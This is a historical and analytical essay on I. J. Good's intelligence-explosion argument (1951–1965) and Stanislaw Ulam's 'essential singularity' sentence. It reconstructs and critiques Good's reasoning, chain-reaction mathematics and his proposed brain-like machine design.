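# I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and Stanislaw Ulam's "essential singularity" as origins of the singularity idea

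## The two texts and their authors

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than people would make the future impossible for people to predict. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea that name. Writers tracing its origin usually go back to two short passages that predate the name, one by the British statistician I. J. Good and one by the Polish-American mathematician Stanislaw Ulam.

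Good's passage comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ulam's passage is a single sentence on the fifth page of *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary for his friend, the Hungarian-American mathematician. In it, Ulam recalls a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live, which gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

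People often quote the two passages together, but the passages have little in common. Good makes an argument that depends entirely on machines designing machines. Ulam only reports a conversation with von Neumann about technology in general, without saying when it took place or who said what, and his sentence does not mention intelligent machines. Vinge quoted both passages in his 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, not the creation of a superhuman intellect.

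### Good, Ulam and von Neumann

Irving John Good (1916–2009), known as Jack, was the son of a London watchmaker and jeweller whose family came from Russian Poland. He took a doctorate in pure mathematics at Cambridge in 1941 and that May reported to Bletchley Park, the centre of British wartime codebreaking. He worked under Alan Turing for two years on the German navy's Enigma cipher. Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, traces Good's whole later career as a statistician to those two years. Good had no graduate training in statistics. Turing taught him the Bayesian approach, which treats probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in.

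The codebreakers needed a quick way to do this by hand, and Turing gave them a unit, the deciban. One divides the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false, takes the base-10 logarithm and multiplies by ten. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false scores 10 decibans. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, a clerk could add up the scores of separate clues. Good spent much of his later life developing this "weight of evidence", and in his 1965 paper he still defined reasoning as logic plus probability.

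In 1943 Good moved to the section at Bletchley that used Colossus, an electronic machine for attacking German teleprinter messages. After the war he taught at Manchester and helped design the Manchester Mark 1, one of the first computers to store its program in memory. From 1948 to 1959 he did secret work for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and during those years he made his first statements about machines that improve on themselves. He then worked for the Admiralty, for the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States and at Oxford. In 1967 he moved to what is now Virginia Tech, where he stayed for the rest of his life. He did not speak publicly about his work with Turing until 1976.

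Good liked to speculate and labeled his speculation as such. In 1962 he edited *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of "partly baked ideas". Cox (2013), in *Good, Irving John*, recounts the rule Good proposed there for the length of such an idea. If its importance is *p*, a number below 1, the author may use at most 10 to the power 4.5*p* words, so an idea of importance close to 1 gets nearly 32,000 words and one of negative importance gets less than one. The titles of his 1959 and 1965 papers also begin with "Speculations", but he meant these papers seriously. In 1965 he wrote that his remarks on ultraintelligent machines might look fanciful to some readers but seemed to him "very real and urgent".

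Stanislaw Ulam (1909–1984) grew up in Lwów, Poland (now Lviv, Ukraine), and earned his doctorate there. He first came to the United States at the end of 1935, at von Neumann's invitation. In early 1944 he joined Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico that built the atomic bomb, and after the war he returned to work on thermonuclear weapons. He and the physicist Edward Teller found the design on which later hydrogen bombs are based. Mathematicians also know him for the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer uses random sampling to estimate a quantity that has no known formula.

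John von Neumann (1903–1957), a banker's son from Budapest, is widely considered one of the great mathematicians of the century. Bochner (1958), in *John von Neumann*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, places his career in mathematics, with close ties to theoretical physics and looser ones to economics. He became interested in computers through his work on fluids. During the Second World War he studied shock waves, whose equations are hard to solve on paper, and concluded that numerical work on electronic machines was the most promising way to get a feeling for how such systems behave. He then worked on a general theory of automata, meant to cover both machines and living organisms, but did not finish it. President Eisenhower named him to the Atomic Energy Commission in October 1954. Doctors found the first signs of a fatal illness the following summer, and he died in Washington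 on 8 February 1957.

Ulam wrote the obituary for the American Mathematical Society after his friend von Neumann died, so von Neumann never saw the sentence that people now quote as his. In a letter of 30 December, Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that he had written the first draft in haste to meet a deadline and had not yet corrected it. The editors recorded receiving the obituary on 8 February 1958, exactly a year after von Neumann's death.

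### What computers could do

In 1951 nearly everyone with access to a computer treated it as a machine for calculation. Von Neumann wanted one to solve his equations of fluid flow, and his wife Klara became one of the first people to code mathematical problems for such machines. By the end of the decade, programs could play draughts and chess, though not very well, and Arthur Samuel's draughts program at IBM improved with practice. Other programs proved theorems in elementary logic and geometry. But Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, wrote that scientists had begun to take thinking machines seriously less because of anything a computer had yet done than because electronics gave them a very fast and reliable way of handling information.

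The perceptron was the most recent development. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had been working on it at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, in a program that Rosenblatt (1962) dates from July 1957. It was an artificial network, loosely modelled on the brain, designed to learn to tell shapes apart without anyone programming in what the shapes were. In the simple version that Good describes, a grid of light-sensitive points stands in for the retina. Random connections, some exciting and some inhibiting, run from the grid to a layer of intermediate units. When *x* exciting and *y* inhibiting points are active, a unit outputs (*x* − *y*)*v*, where *v* is a number that the machine can change. The outputs go to response units, and when the response is the one the experimenter wants, the experimenter lets the machine raise the *v* of the units that contributed to it. After enough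 repetitions, the machine usually gives the wanted response.

IBM hired Good as a consultant for a few weeks in 1958 and 1959, partly to evaluate the perceptron, according to the biographical entry *Irving John (Jack) Good*. A perceptron could apparently tell whether a shape was in the left or right half of its grid, and Good had heard a rumour that it could tell squares from circles. He suspected that a trained machine might do the latter simply because any new square would overlap heavily with one used in its training. Rosenblatt had withdrawn his mathematical theorems, and nobody had properly reported the experiments. Good's list of Rosenblatt's main contributions begins with choosing a good name and the accompanying publicity, including a $100,000 grant. Still, Good thought the line of research was worth pursuing.

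Little had changed six years later. In the 1965 paper Good expected the best intellectual work of the near future to come from people and computers in close partnership, with the computer supplying speed and accuracy and the person supplying imagination. He wrote that a chess player could already use a computer as "rough paper", a phrase he borrowed from Max Newman, his old chief at Bletchley. A machine might occasionally beat a grandmaster with an opening trap stored in its memory, but Good thought that would be "a hollow victory". He reasoned from a definition of ultraintelligence and had no program that came anywhere near it.

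### Chain reactions and critical size

In 1959, Good paired the word "explosion" with "critical size", another term from the theory of nuclear chain reactions. In a chain reaction, each event can set off further events of the same kind. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, while others escape through the surface of the metal or are absorbed by nuclei that do not split. Whether the reaction grows or dies out depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. In a small lump of uranium, many neutrons escape and the average stays below one. A larger lump of the same shape has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. The critical size is the size at which the average reaches exactly one.

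If each event has *m* successors on average, the expected number of events after *k* generations is the starting number times *m* to the power *k*. After 50 generations, a thousand neutrons become about 117,000 if *m* is 1.1 and about five if *m* is 0.9. Near the critical size, a small change in conditions therefore determines whether the chain reaction grows or dies out.

Ulam had worked on this mathematics himself. *Theory of Multiplicative Processes*, a Los Alamos report by Hawkins and Ulam of November 1944, proves the rule for the average and then deals with the effects of chance, which the average does not show. Below the critical size, a chain with no outside source of neutrons is certain to die out. Above it, a chain may grow without limit or die out. The probability *x* that the descendants of a single neutron die out is the smallest non-negative solution of *f*(*x*) = *x*, where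 *f*(*x*) = *p*₀ + *p*₁*x* + *p*₂*x*² + … and *p*ₙ is the probability that a neutron has exactly *n* successors.

For example, suppose a neutron has two successors with probability 0.55 and none with probability 0.45, so the average is again 1.1. The equation becomes 0.45 + 0.55*x*² = *x*, and its smaller solution is 9/11. A chain that starts from one neutron therefore has about an 82 percent chance of fizzling out, even above the critical size. Luck matters far less if a hundred neutrons start independent chains, because the chance that all of them fail is about two in a billion.

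Good's idea began as a comparison that Turing made in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) between the computers of his day and an atomic pile below the critical size. An idea that a person puts into the machine is like a neutron entering the pile from outside, and it causes a disturbance that soon dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance would keep growing. Turing asked whether minds and machines might also have a critical size. Good argued in 1959 that a mechanical brain would probably be of little real use until it came near the critical size, so the transition to very good machines would be short. Neither of them measured anything corresponding to the multiplication factor *m*. It can be measured for neutrons, but the comparison does not establish whether such a number exists for ideas, or for machines that design machines, or whether it would be above or below one.

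### The dates

- 1951: Good puts forward an early version of his argument.
- 1958: Ulam's obituary of von Neumann appears.
- 1959: IBM issues Good's paper on perceptrons, which ends with the "explosion" and the critical size.
- 1962: Good brings out *The Scientist Speculates*, and in October he gives a talk in Los Angeles that he later works into his best-known paper.
- 1965: *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* appears in the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*. Good had finished the first draft in April 1963.
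- 1983: Vinge writes of a coming "singularity" in the magazine *Omni*.
- 1993: Vinge's essay on the technological singularity quotes Ulam and Good together.

Good's IBM paper began as a lecture he gave at the company's laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, on 17 December 1958, the year Ulam's obituary of von Neumann came out. The order of events is evidence against a connection between the two. Good had been making his argument since 1951, years before Ulam's sentence was in print. The conversation Ulam remembered must have taken place before February 1957, so the lecture cannot have prompted it. Good's paper does cite von Neumann, but for his work on getting reliable results from unreliable components, and it cites nothing by Ulam.

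## Good's argument from 1951 to 1965

Good first mentioned the subject in print in 1951, in a few lines of his review of *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, a set of lectures on large-scale computing by the British physicist Douglas Hartree. Hartree had kept an open mind on whether people would ever build machines that "think for themselves", meaning machines that handle symbols in unpredictable but useful ways. Good thought Hartree had overlooked that if a future machine could do this, a machine designed before 1948 presumably could too, however inconveniently. A general-purpose computer can carry out any procedure that someone manages to write as a program, so the older machine lacked only the program and a source of randomness. An operator could supply the randomness by putting random numbers in the machine's store.

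Good added that a machine "so nearly human (or perhaps superhuman)" could become a modern oracle. He wrote that a machine would probably reach the threshold between being man's intellectual inferior and his superior if it "could do its own programming". He stopped there, remarking that such speculations would not suit the matter-of-fact style of Hartree's book.

The 1951 review does not describe an intelligence explosion, because Good did not write that the machine would program itself better than people had programmed it, or that the improved machine would then write a still better program. He treated self-programming as a sign that a machine had caught up with people, whereas in his 1965 argument a machine is good at design because it has already overtaken them. A machine could pass the 1951 test, program itself about as well as a person would, and get no better.

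### The design loop in 1959

Good published the loop in June 1959, in the IBM paper on perceptrons. It appears on page 17, the last page of the text, after a long discussion of nerve cells, random networks and Rosenblatt's work. Good wrote that once people have a good enough machine, they can have it design a better one, and an "explosion" will clearly follow. He predicted that machines would take over every scientific and technical problem and that people would no longer need to work.

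Good put the machine's price at $100 million but did not say how capable it had to be to count as "good enough". As he worded it, the machine only has to design a machine better than itself. It does not have to outdo people at everything, so it could be brilliant at engineering but very bad at conversation.

Earlier in the paper, Good had described another way for a machine to improve. By his definition, an organization with an aim learns if it uses experience to change its procedure for pursuing that aim in ways that tend to improve the procedure. The method of making those changes is itself a procedure, which he called type II. A chess program that adjusts its play after each game is learning in the ordinary sense. If it also finds better ways of adjusting its play, it is doing type II learning, and there could be further types above that. Later writers would call this recursive self-improvement,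 in this case within a single machine. Good used the idea to speculate about the layers of the cerebral cortex and did not connect it with the intelligence explosion.

He also saw that a machine that rewards itself for improvement must be able to recognize improvement. For a simple task, such as sorting points that fall into clusters, his answer was a formula that measures how well the machine has separated them. For more general tasks, Good wanted a measure of how simple a description is, and until someone found an adequate one, he thought the machine should at least tend to favor simple hypotheses. A machine that designs machines needs a much broader measure, because it must judge which of two designs would be more intelligent. In the passage on the explosion, Good did not ask where that measure would come from.

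### The short transition

In the last paragraph of the 1959 paper, Good predicted "only a very short transition period" between having no very good machines and having a great many superb ones, because he thought a mechanical brain would be of little use below the critical size. He gave no figure for the length of this period.

The comparison with a chain reaction supports a sudden change in behavior at a certain size, but it does not by itself show that growth would be fast. The speed of a chain reaction depends on both the number of successors per event and the length of a generation. In a bomb, a generation of neutrons lasts roughly a hundred-millionth of a second. If the number of neutrons rises by 10 percent in each generation, it doubles in a little over seven generations, or less than a millionth of a second. For machines, a generation is the time it takes to design, build and teach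 the next one. If that took two years, a gain of 10 percent per generation would take nearly fifteen years to produce a doubling.

So Good needed either quick generations or large gains, and he argued for neither. Elsewhere in the paper, he guessed that within ten years electronic units might work a million times as fast as neurons. That would shorten the thinking part of a generation, but it would not speed up the manufacture of parts. He offered the figure as a reason to believe that people could build an artificial brain, and did not apply it to the length of the transition.

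In his paragraph, the critical size is the size at which a machine becomes useful, and it also seems to be the size at which machines can take over the design of their successors. These two sizes could be far apart. A machine might be useful for translation or bookkeeping for many years without being able to improve on its own design, and in that case the transition would be long.

Good's practical advice works only if machines can be useful without being critical. He had distinguished two ways of designing an intelligent machine. One was to imitate the brain's structure. The other was to analyse a particular intelligent activity, such as playing draughts or proving theorems, and program a general-purpose computer to do it. In the last sentence of the paper, Good called the work on general-purpose computers especially important because it would "lengthen the transition period" and give people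 a chance to adapt.

Good did not explain how. Presumably he thought that programs, unlike artificial brains, could be useful one at a time, so people would get used to partly intelligent machines before anyone built a critical one. But he expected the eventual machine to combine a general-purpose computer with a partly random, brain-like network. He considered only the warning that work on programs would give people, not that it would also develop half of that machine and so might bring the explosion forward.

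### From lizard to Newton

Two years later Good wrote up the argument for general readers in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). Good, Mayne and Maynard Smith (1962) list the essay among the contributions to *The Scientist Speculates* that they received in October 1961. It begins with a remark Good had often heard at computing symposia, that a computer can only follow its program, unless it breaks down. If that meant a machine could never do better than its makers, there could be no design loop.

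Good answered with a proof in elementary geometry. It shows that a triangle AOB with equal sides OA and OB also has equal angles at A and B, by comparing the triangle with its mirror image, BOA. OA equals OB, OB equals OA, and the angle at O is the same in both, so the two triangles are congruent and their base angles match. Good gave this as an example of a computer's proof that was better than its programmers would have thought of. The Greek geometer Pappus had given the same proof in antiquity, and Good admitted that programs had so far produced little really original thought. But the example only had to show that a program can surprise the people who wrote it.

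Good then gave the fullest account in the four texts of how a machine would come to design others. The main problem, he thought, was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution had taken billions of years to produce a baby, and only a million of those years involved human forms, so he reasoned that most of the difficulty must lie far below the human level. Once people had built the equivalent of a lizard, they could probably build the equivalent of a baby at many times the expense. From there "a further small percentage increase in cost" would take them to the baby Newton and beyond. They could then educate the machine, explain to it how it was built and have it design one that was larger and "far more economical".

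Good now says that people teach the machine how to build machines, so it starts with whatever its makers know. He also uses "better" to mean cheaper and larger, a meaning it did not have in 1959.

The evolutionary argument is less secure than it looks, because the time evolution took over a step is a poor guide to how much work that step would take an engineer. Evolution was not directed at producing intelligence quickly, and most of those billions of years might have gone into developing cells, digestion and bones, which a machine does not need. In 1959 Good himself called natural evolution "extremely wasteful and blind" and contrasted it with artificial selection, which people can control intelligently.

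In 1962 Good wrote that there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science", and that medicine and information retrieval, among other subjects, would "make giant strides every month". He added that human scientists might have to take a secondary role. In a note, he defined "explosive" as far faster than anything that had ever occurred in any science. This definition compares speeds and does not require growth to be unlimited or to keep accelerating, so a single sustained jump to ten times the previous record speed would presumably count.

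Good distinguished this from the progress that people would make on their own. He expected work on artificial intelligence to expand exponentially for about eight years, thanks to better computers and, even more, better programming. He could not easily see where it would level off. He thought much depended on whether people could program a computer effectively in ordinary typed language. He believed this would become possible if and only if nearly perfect mechanical translation did, because translation requires a deep analysis of meaning. His 1951 argument was also about programming, but there the machine wrote the program, rather than a person writing it in plain English.

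In the same note, Good cites two earlier sources for the explosion, the IBM paper and the 1951 review. The IBM paper does contain the idea, but the review contains only the self-programming threshold and the oracle. Good may well have had the whole idea by 1951 and left it out of a review that was already straying from its subject. In the appendix to the anthology, Good and colleagues remark that their contributors had often said similar things before, "sometimes years before, at least in conversation". But his citing the review eleven years later is weak evidence of what he had in mind when he wrote it. The IBM paper is the earliest text that contains the loop, although Good may have described the loop some months earlier, in the lecture the paper was based on.

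### The doubts of 1962

Good then admitted that his forecast might be wrong. People might have to settle for machines that were "merely fantastically useful", with a modicum of intelligence and an immense memory. These machines would transform research and trade. They would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of the results would look uninspired by the standards of gifted people. Good called this limit a "ceiling" on machine intelligence. He thought it "odds on", meaning more likely than not, that no ceiling existed, but he gave no reason.

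If there was a ceiling, he wrote, the main hope of an explosive development in the sciences and arts would be specially bred men and women. He suggested that the ceiling might last only until these geniuses attacked the problem. For Good, the explosion needed a designer cleverer than the present ones, and it did not matter in principle whether that designer was a machine or a person. On this view, a ceiling might reflect how clever the builders are rather than a permanent limit on machines.

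The ceiling he described lies below the level of gifted people, and he did not consider one slightly above it. If machines could become only somewhat cleverer than Newton, they might still speed up science a great deal, especially if there were many of them, but the series of ever better designers would soon end.

In a note to the passage about the baby Newton, Good raised the more specific worry that any brain, real or artificial, with more than a certain number of neurons might run into insuperable problems of organisation and become "mentally unbalanced", just as businesses and countries can grow too large. This would explain why people associate genius with madness, and why human beings in general are not much more intelligent than they are. Good preferred other explanations. Geniuses and madmen have often been treated badly in their youth. A neuron may already be as small as it can be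 without too much noise in its signals, a larger head would make a person top-heavy, and a taller body would strain the bones. Most of these are limits on bodies, and the ones about heads and bones would not apply to a machine in a building. If these limits are what keeps human brains small, the size of human brains is no evidence that a larger brain would fail.

But the worry about organisation applies directly to Good's plan, in which the machine would design a larger machine. If a selfish machine refused to design its own replacement, Good's remedy was to let it improve itself, "for example, by becoming larger". Either way the improvement depends partly on size, which he had suggested might cause trouble. He was also confident that several machines could exchange information quickly enough to act as one, without the slow speech that holds up human committees. He thought the builders didn't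 need to work out how, because the machines would suggest the method, but this is little help if organisation is the one problem a large machine cannot solve.

The equipment of the time could run only small artificial neural networks, so no one could test whether large ones would suddenly become useful, as Good hoped, or fall into disorder. Good reported a warning from a colleague, R. A. Fairthorne, that experiments on networks with too few components may be very misleading. Engineers know a similar "scale effect", in which a small model behaves differently from the full-size machine.

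The last doubt in the essay comes from the associate editor, Alan James Mayne. He raised it in a bracketed paragraph at the end, signed "A. Ed.", the abbreviation Good and colleagues use for his position. Mayne wrote that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make appreciable progress on them. His example was psychical research, where many of the best scientists had worked for decades without a decisive result. He added that human scientists might have an advantage in such fields, because they could get clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

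The example is poor, since the lack of results may only mean that there is nothing to find. The general point is better, because a field can be slow when its problems are inherently hard or its evidence takes years to collect, and more intelligence would then help less than Good assumed. This objection has some force against his forecast for science. It affects his argument about machines designing better machines only if machine design is itself one of the intractable problems, which his essay doesn't rule out.

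### The inference of 1965

By the time Good's best-known paper appeared, the phrase had become "intelligence explosion". Where he uses it, he cites his own 1951 review, 1959 IBM paper and 1962 essay. He found it curious that people made the point "so seldom outside of science fiction".

In 1962 Good wrote of an explosion in science, which needs experiments, instruments and time as well as intelligence. In 1965 he wrote of an explosion in intelligence, so he had only to show that machines get better at designing machines. His starting point also changed, from a "good enough" machine in 1959 to an educated Newton in 1962 and an ultraintelligent machine in 1965.

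Good went from defining such a machine to the intelligence explosion in one sentence. The full argument, including the steps he left unstated, is as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. This is Good's definition.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. Good states this.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any human at designing machines. This follows from 1 and 2.
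4. People design the first ultraintelligent machine. Good implies this when he calls the machine "the last invention that man need ever make".
5. A better machine than the first one is possible, and a designer far better than people could find the design. Good assumes this.
6. So the first ultraintelligent machine can design a machine better than itself. This follows from 3, 4 and 5.
7. The better machine is also a better designer, and the same is true of each machine after it. Good assumes this.
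8. Each improvement is large, and each takes little time. Good assumes this too.
9. So machine intelligence rises very fast and leaves human intelligence far behind.

The inference from 1 and 2 to 3 is sound, and it makes the passage persuasive, but it shows only that the machine is a better designer than people are. Good also needs the fourth step to show that the machine can design a better machine than itself. If the ultraintelligent machine is the best design people can manage, a much better designer should be able to improve on it, provided a better design exists.

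The fourth step is hard to reconcile with Good's own expectations. He thought the first machine would probably contain a vast artificial neural network that learned from rewards and punishments. In 1959 he had pointed out that people might copy the structure of the brain without understanding it, and that random connections could solve some design problems "by simply evading them". People who built a machine this way would not fully understand its construction, so they could not fully teach it to the machine. The machine might still improve on their methods by choosing better parameters or a better course of training. But even if it were a far better engineer than its makers, it might not be able to work out why it is intelligent.

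The fifth step is where the ceiling Good worried about in 1962 becomes relevant. That ceiling was set below gifted people, so a machine that meets his definition by far surpassing every human has already passed it. The definition does not exclude a ceiling just above the first ultraintelligent machine, which would still stop the process.

Most of the explosion comes from steps 7 and 8. Suppose the first machine scores 100 for intelligence, the next scores 110, and every later gain is half the one before. The scores run 100, 110, 115, 117.5 and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said it would, but none reaches 120. If each machine is instead 10 percent better than the last, the scores run 100, 110, 121, 133.1, and the eighth improvement takes them past 200. Good's sentence fits both series. The second requires each machine to find the next improvement as easily as its less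 clever predecessor found the last, even though the easy improvements have already been made. Even then, the series gives no dates, because Good did not estimate how long a machine would take to design and build its successor.

Good's claim that the intelligence of man "would be left far behind" doesn't require an explosion, because a machine that far surpasses every human has already left human intelligence far behind. An explosion would quickly make the gap much larger, but this depends on the two assumptions in steps 7 and 8. Later writers who tried to make the argument exact began from this passage. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers credits Good with the basic argument. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, treats it as a question about the growth that comes from reinvesting cognitive work.

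### Getting to the first machine

The 1965 definition sets the explosion's starting point so high that Good had to explain how people would reach it without help from the explosion. He did so in reply to B. V. Bowden, a British scientist who had argued on television in August 1962 that building a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because people can produce human brains more easily by having children. Good took this as proof that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

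This answers Bowden if doubling the cost would be enough. Bowden had compared the price of a machine with the price of a child, but having children the ordinary way does not produce a mind that far surpasses everyone. Good's doubling is a guess. It resembles the "small percentage increase" that separated the baby from the baby Newton in 1962, but it has to account for a larger difference, between an ordinary person and something well beyond the cleverest person who ever lived.

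Good explains why he thought the distance short later in the paper, when he discusses how babies learn words. A baby starts out knowing comparatively little and becomes familiar with objects and the sounds of speech. Good considered this ability not much more remarkable than what lower animals achieve, but more remarkable than anything later in the child's intellectual development. If he was right, "most of the struggle" in building an ultraintelligent machine would be to build one with the intelligence of an ape. In 1962 he had placed the hard part lower, at the level of a lizard, but the reasoning is similar: the difference between a dull person and a genius is small compared with everything that both can do.

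In 1959 Good noted that a chimpanzee has almost as many cortical neurons as a human. If so, a modest difference in the number of neurons can accompany a very large difference in ability, which supports his argument. But in the 1965 paper he also cites an estimate that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a human, and adds, "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!" If they are not, then tripling the number of neurons is not enough for ultraintelligence, and doubling the cost of a machine would have to buy something besides size.

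Good expressed more doubt about whether people would build an ultraintelligent machine than about whether an intelligence explosion would follow. In the paper's conclusions he called it "more probable than not" that people would build the machine within the century. He gave no such odds for the next step, writing that the machine would be the last invention people need make "since it will lead to" an intelligence explosion. In 1951 he had written "probably" about the threshold. In 1959 he wrote that the explosion would "clearly" occur, and in 1962 and 1965 that it would "unquestionably" occur, even though steps 5, 7 and 8 are open to question and he had raised some of the questions himself.

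Good declined to speculate about the machines that would come after the intelligence explosion. Ultraintelligent machines would design them all, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" But people would have to build the first ultraintelligent machine, and he devoted most of the paper to how they might do that.

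## How Good expected the machine to be built, and when

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to combine an ordinary general-purpose computer with a large network of artificial neurons. The computer would handle the kinds of thinking that people had analysed completely, and the network would handle the kinds that nobody could spell out. In the 1959 paper, Good compared this to the division between the conscious and unconscious mind. People work through a logical argument consciously, but they recognize a face at once, even if they could not draw it.

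Good thought the connections in the network should be at least partly random. He argued that a large enough random network contains every smaller network the machine will ever need, whereas a designer who plans each connection may rule out a useful one. He took up the zoologist J. Z. Young's suggestion that young brains have more randomness and become less flexible as they use it up in learning. Good guessed that learning starts in the outer layers of the cortex and works inward, and that deeper layers handle higher types of learning, such as Type II learning, in which a machine improves its own way of learning.

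In 1962 Good was less committed to the network. He wrote that people might need it if better programming alone did not produce a computer that could take instructions in ordinary language. They would train it like a baby, at first by demonstration, reward and punishment, and later by talking to it as well. The stages on his route from a lizard to a baby to a baby Newton are therefore levels of "latent intelligence", meaning what a machine could learn rather than what it already knows. Skill at games such as draughts was not a stage on the route, since computers could already play draughts and Good described the lizard as "totally unable to play draughts".

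In a 1959 lecture in Westchester County, Good had mentioned an even simpler starting point, an artificial lobster with only 20 neurons, to which people might add more until it could learn. John Griffith had told him about the idea of simulating an animal with very few neurons. Good was "rather shaken" by the thought of a large steel lobster wandering about the county.

### The problem of recall

By 1965 the network was the main part of Good's design, largely because of memory. He estimated that a person can learn at most ten million statements in a lifetime, and a computer could already store that many. But he considered it almost magical that people can find the right memory from a few vague clues, as when they try to think of someone's name.

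He compared recall to a search for a document in a library by means of index terms. Each clue changes the probability that a particular memory is the right one. If the clues are independent of one another, their effects add up:

log P(*D* | *W*₁, …, *W*ₘ) = log P(*D*) + I(*D* : *W*₁) + … + I(*D* : *W*ₘ)

Here *D* is the memory, each *W* is a clue, and I(*D* : *W*) is the logarithm of the factor by which the clue multiplies the probability of *D*. Suppose a name is one of 10,000 equally likely names. If one clue makes it 20 times as likely and another 50 times, its probability rises to one in ten. The formula is Bayes' theorem written as a sum, much like the scores that clerks added up at Bletchley.

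Real clues overlap, so if someone has already remembered that a man has red hair, his freckles help less than they would by themselves. The exact formula therefore needs a correction for every pair of clues, another for every group of three, and so on. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 450 million pairs and 4.5 trillion groups of three. Nobody hears enough language to learn how strongly each pair goes together, let alone each group of three. Good thought that the way the brain stores memories nevertheless lets it take account of these corrections.

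He also thought that neurons are much too slow to check memories one at a time, so the brain must search many of them at once. He expected computers to become about a million times as fast as neurons. At best, one processor could then do the work of a million neurons, and since the human cortex has about five billion, a machine would still need some 5,000 processors working simultaneously. Good himself guessed that it would need millions of units, and he called such a machine "ultraparallel". To connect them, he suggested putting a tiny short-range radio transmitter and receiver in many of the units. Two artificial neurons on the same frequency would be connected, and reward would strengthen the connection by making the tuning more accurate. He admitted that a machine with reliable parts might just possibly need less parallel processing, since some of the brain's activity only makes up for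 neurons that fail.

### Cell assemblies and subassemblies

Good's theory of how the brain stores memories modifies one that the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb published in 1949. Hebb proposed that a single element of consciousness, such as a word or a familiar phrase, corresponds to a cell assembly, a very large group of neurons that excite one another and so stay active together for up to half a second. An active assembly suppresses the rest of the cortex enough to keep any other assembly from becoming very active. It then tires and breaks up, and another takes its place. A ten-second sentence is a sequence of about twenty assemblies.

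Hebb did not at first include any inhibition. His student P. M. Milner pointed out that an assembly would then spread through the whole cortex, so a brain could end up with only one. Milner therefore assumed that neurons inhibit their neighbours. Good preferred a central control, and adopted the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield's idea that an older region deep in the brain governs the cortex. This region stimulates the cortex when it is quiet, until an assembly fires, and inhibits the neurons that are not yet active when the cortex is busy. Good called the system a "cerebral atomic reactor" because the central control keeps activity within the brain from growing out of control. In 1959 he had used the nuclear comparison differently, to describe the size that a machine must reach to be useful.

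Good's main addition was the subassembly, a smaller and more densely connected group of neurons within an assembly. He supposed that when an assembly breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds but sometimes for several minutes. They are too weak to dominate the cortex, so the person is not conscious of them, but they help determine which assembly fires next.

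Good illustrated this with people who can recite several hundred digits of pi, such as the mathematician A. C. Aitken and the singer Tom Lehrer. If such a person has one assembly for each of the ten digits, the last digit recited is not enough to determine the next, because in 3.14159265 the first 1 is followed by 4 and the second by 5. The last six digits might be enough (415926, for example, is followed by 5), but the brain would have to keep track of them and their order. In Good's theory, each digit's assembly leaves behind subassemblies that die out one after another, so the ones still active indicate how long ago the person recited that digit. Together, the subassemblies still active from the last six digits activate the assembly for the next one. Good suggested a possible test based on the speed of recitation. If the person recites too slowly, the subassemblies should die out too soon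 and the recitation should fail, so the slowest workable speed would show how long they last.

Good followed Hebb in attributing long-term memory to the strengths of synapses, the junctions between neurons. When a synapse helps make a neuron fire, it has a small chance of becoming one step stronger. When it goes unused for some time, it has a small chance of becoming one step weaker. This would explain why unused memories fade and why synapses do not all end up at full strength. Good proposed the same rule for the machine's artificial neurons. The designer sets these chances and experience does not alter them, so the rule provides for ordinary learning but not for type II. A better learning rule would apparently require designing a better machine.

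### How associations overlap

Two assemblies can share subassemblies, and Good took the shared subassemblies to be the physical form of the association between two ideas. When one assembly breaks up, the shared subassemblies stay active and make the other assembly more likely to fire.

Good dealt with overlapping clues by counting the neurons they share only once. Suppose that *B* and *C* are clues that have just been active and *A* is the memory. The push toward *A* comes from the subassemblies that *A* shares with *B* and those that it shares with *C*. Some subassemblies belong to all three, but their neurons can push only once, so the total is |*A.B*| + |*A.C*| − |*A.B.C*|, where the bars stand for the strength of each shared set. The correction for the overlap between *B* and *C* follows from where the neurons are, so the brain does not have to look it up.

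Good guessed that an assembly takes up about a thirtieth of the cortex. He based this on a method of indexing documents by punching holes at random positions in a card, which works best when about half the positions are punched. If a card holds 20 index terms, each term should use a fraction *f* of the positions such that (1 − *f*)²⁰ = ½, which makes *f* about 1/29. He chose 20 because twenty questions is "a reasonably fair game", and admitted that the result was not much better than a guess.

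Two assemblies with no earlier connection should then share about 1/900 of the cortex by chance, or 5.6 million neurons. Three should share about 185,000, six should share about seven neurons, and seven should share less than one. So the brain could register overlaps among about six ideas at a time. Good did not think this limit mattered much, because statisticians usually find that such complicated interactions are small enough to ignore.

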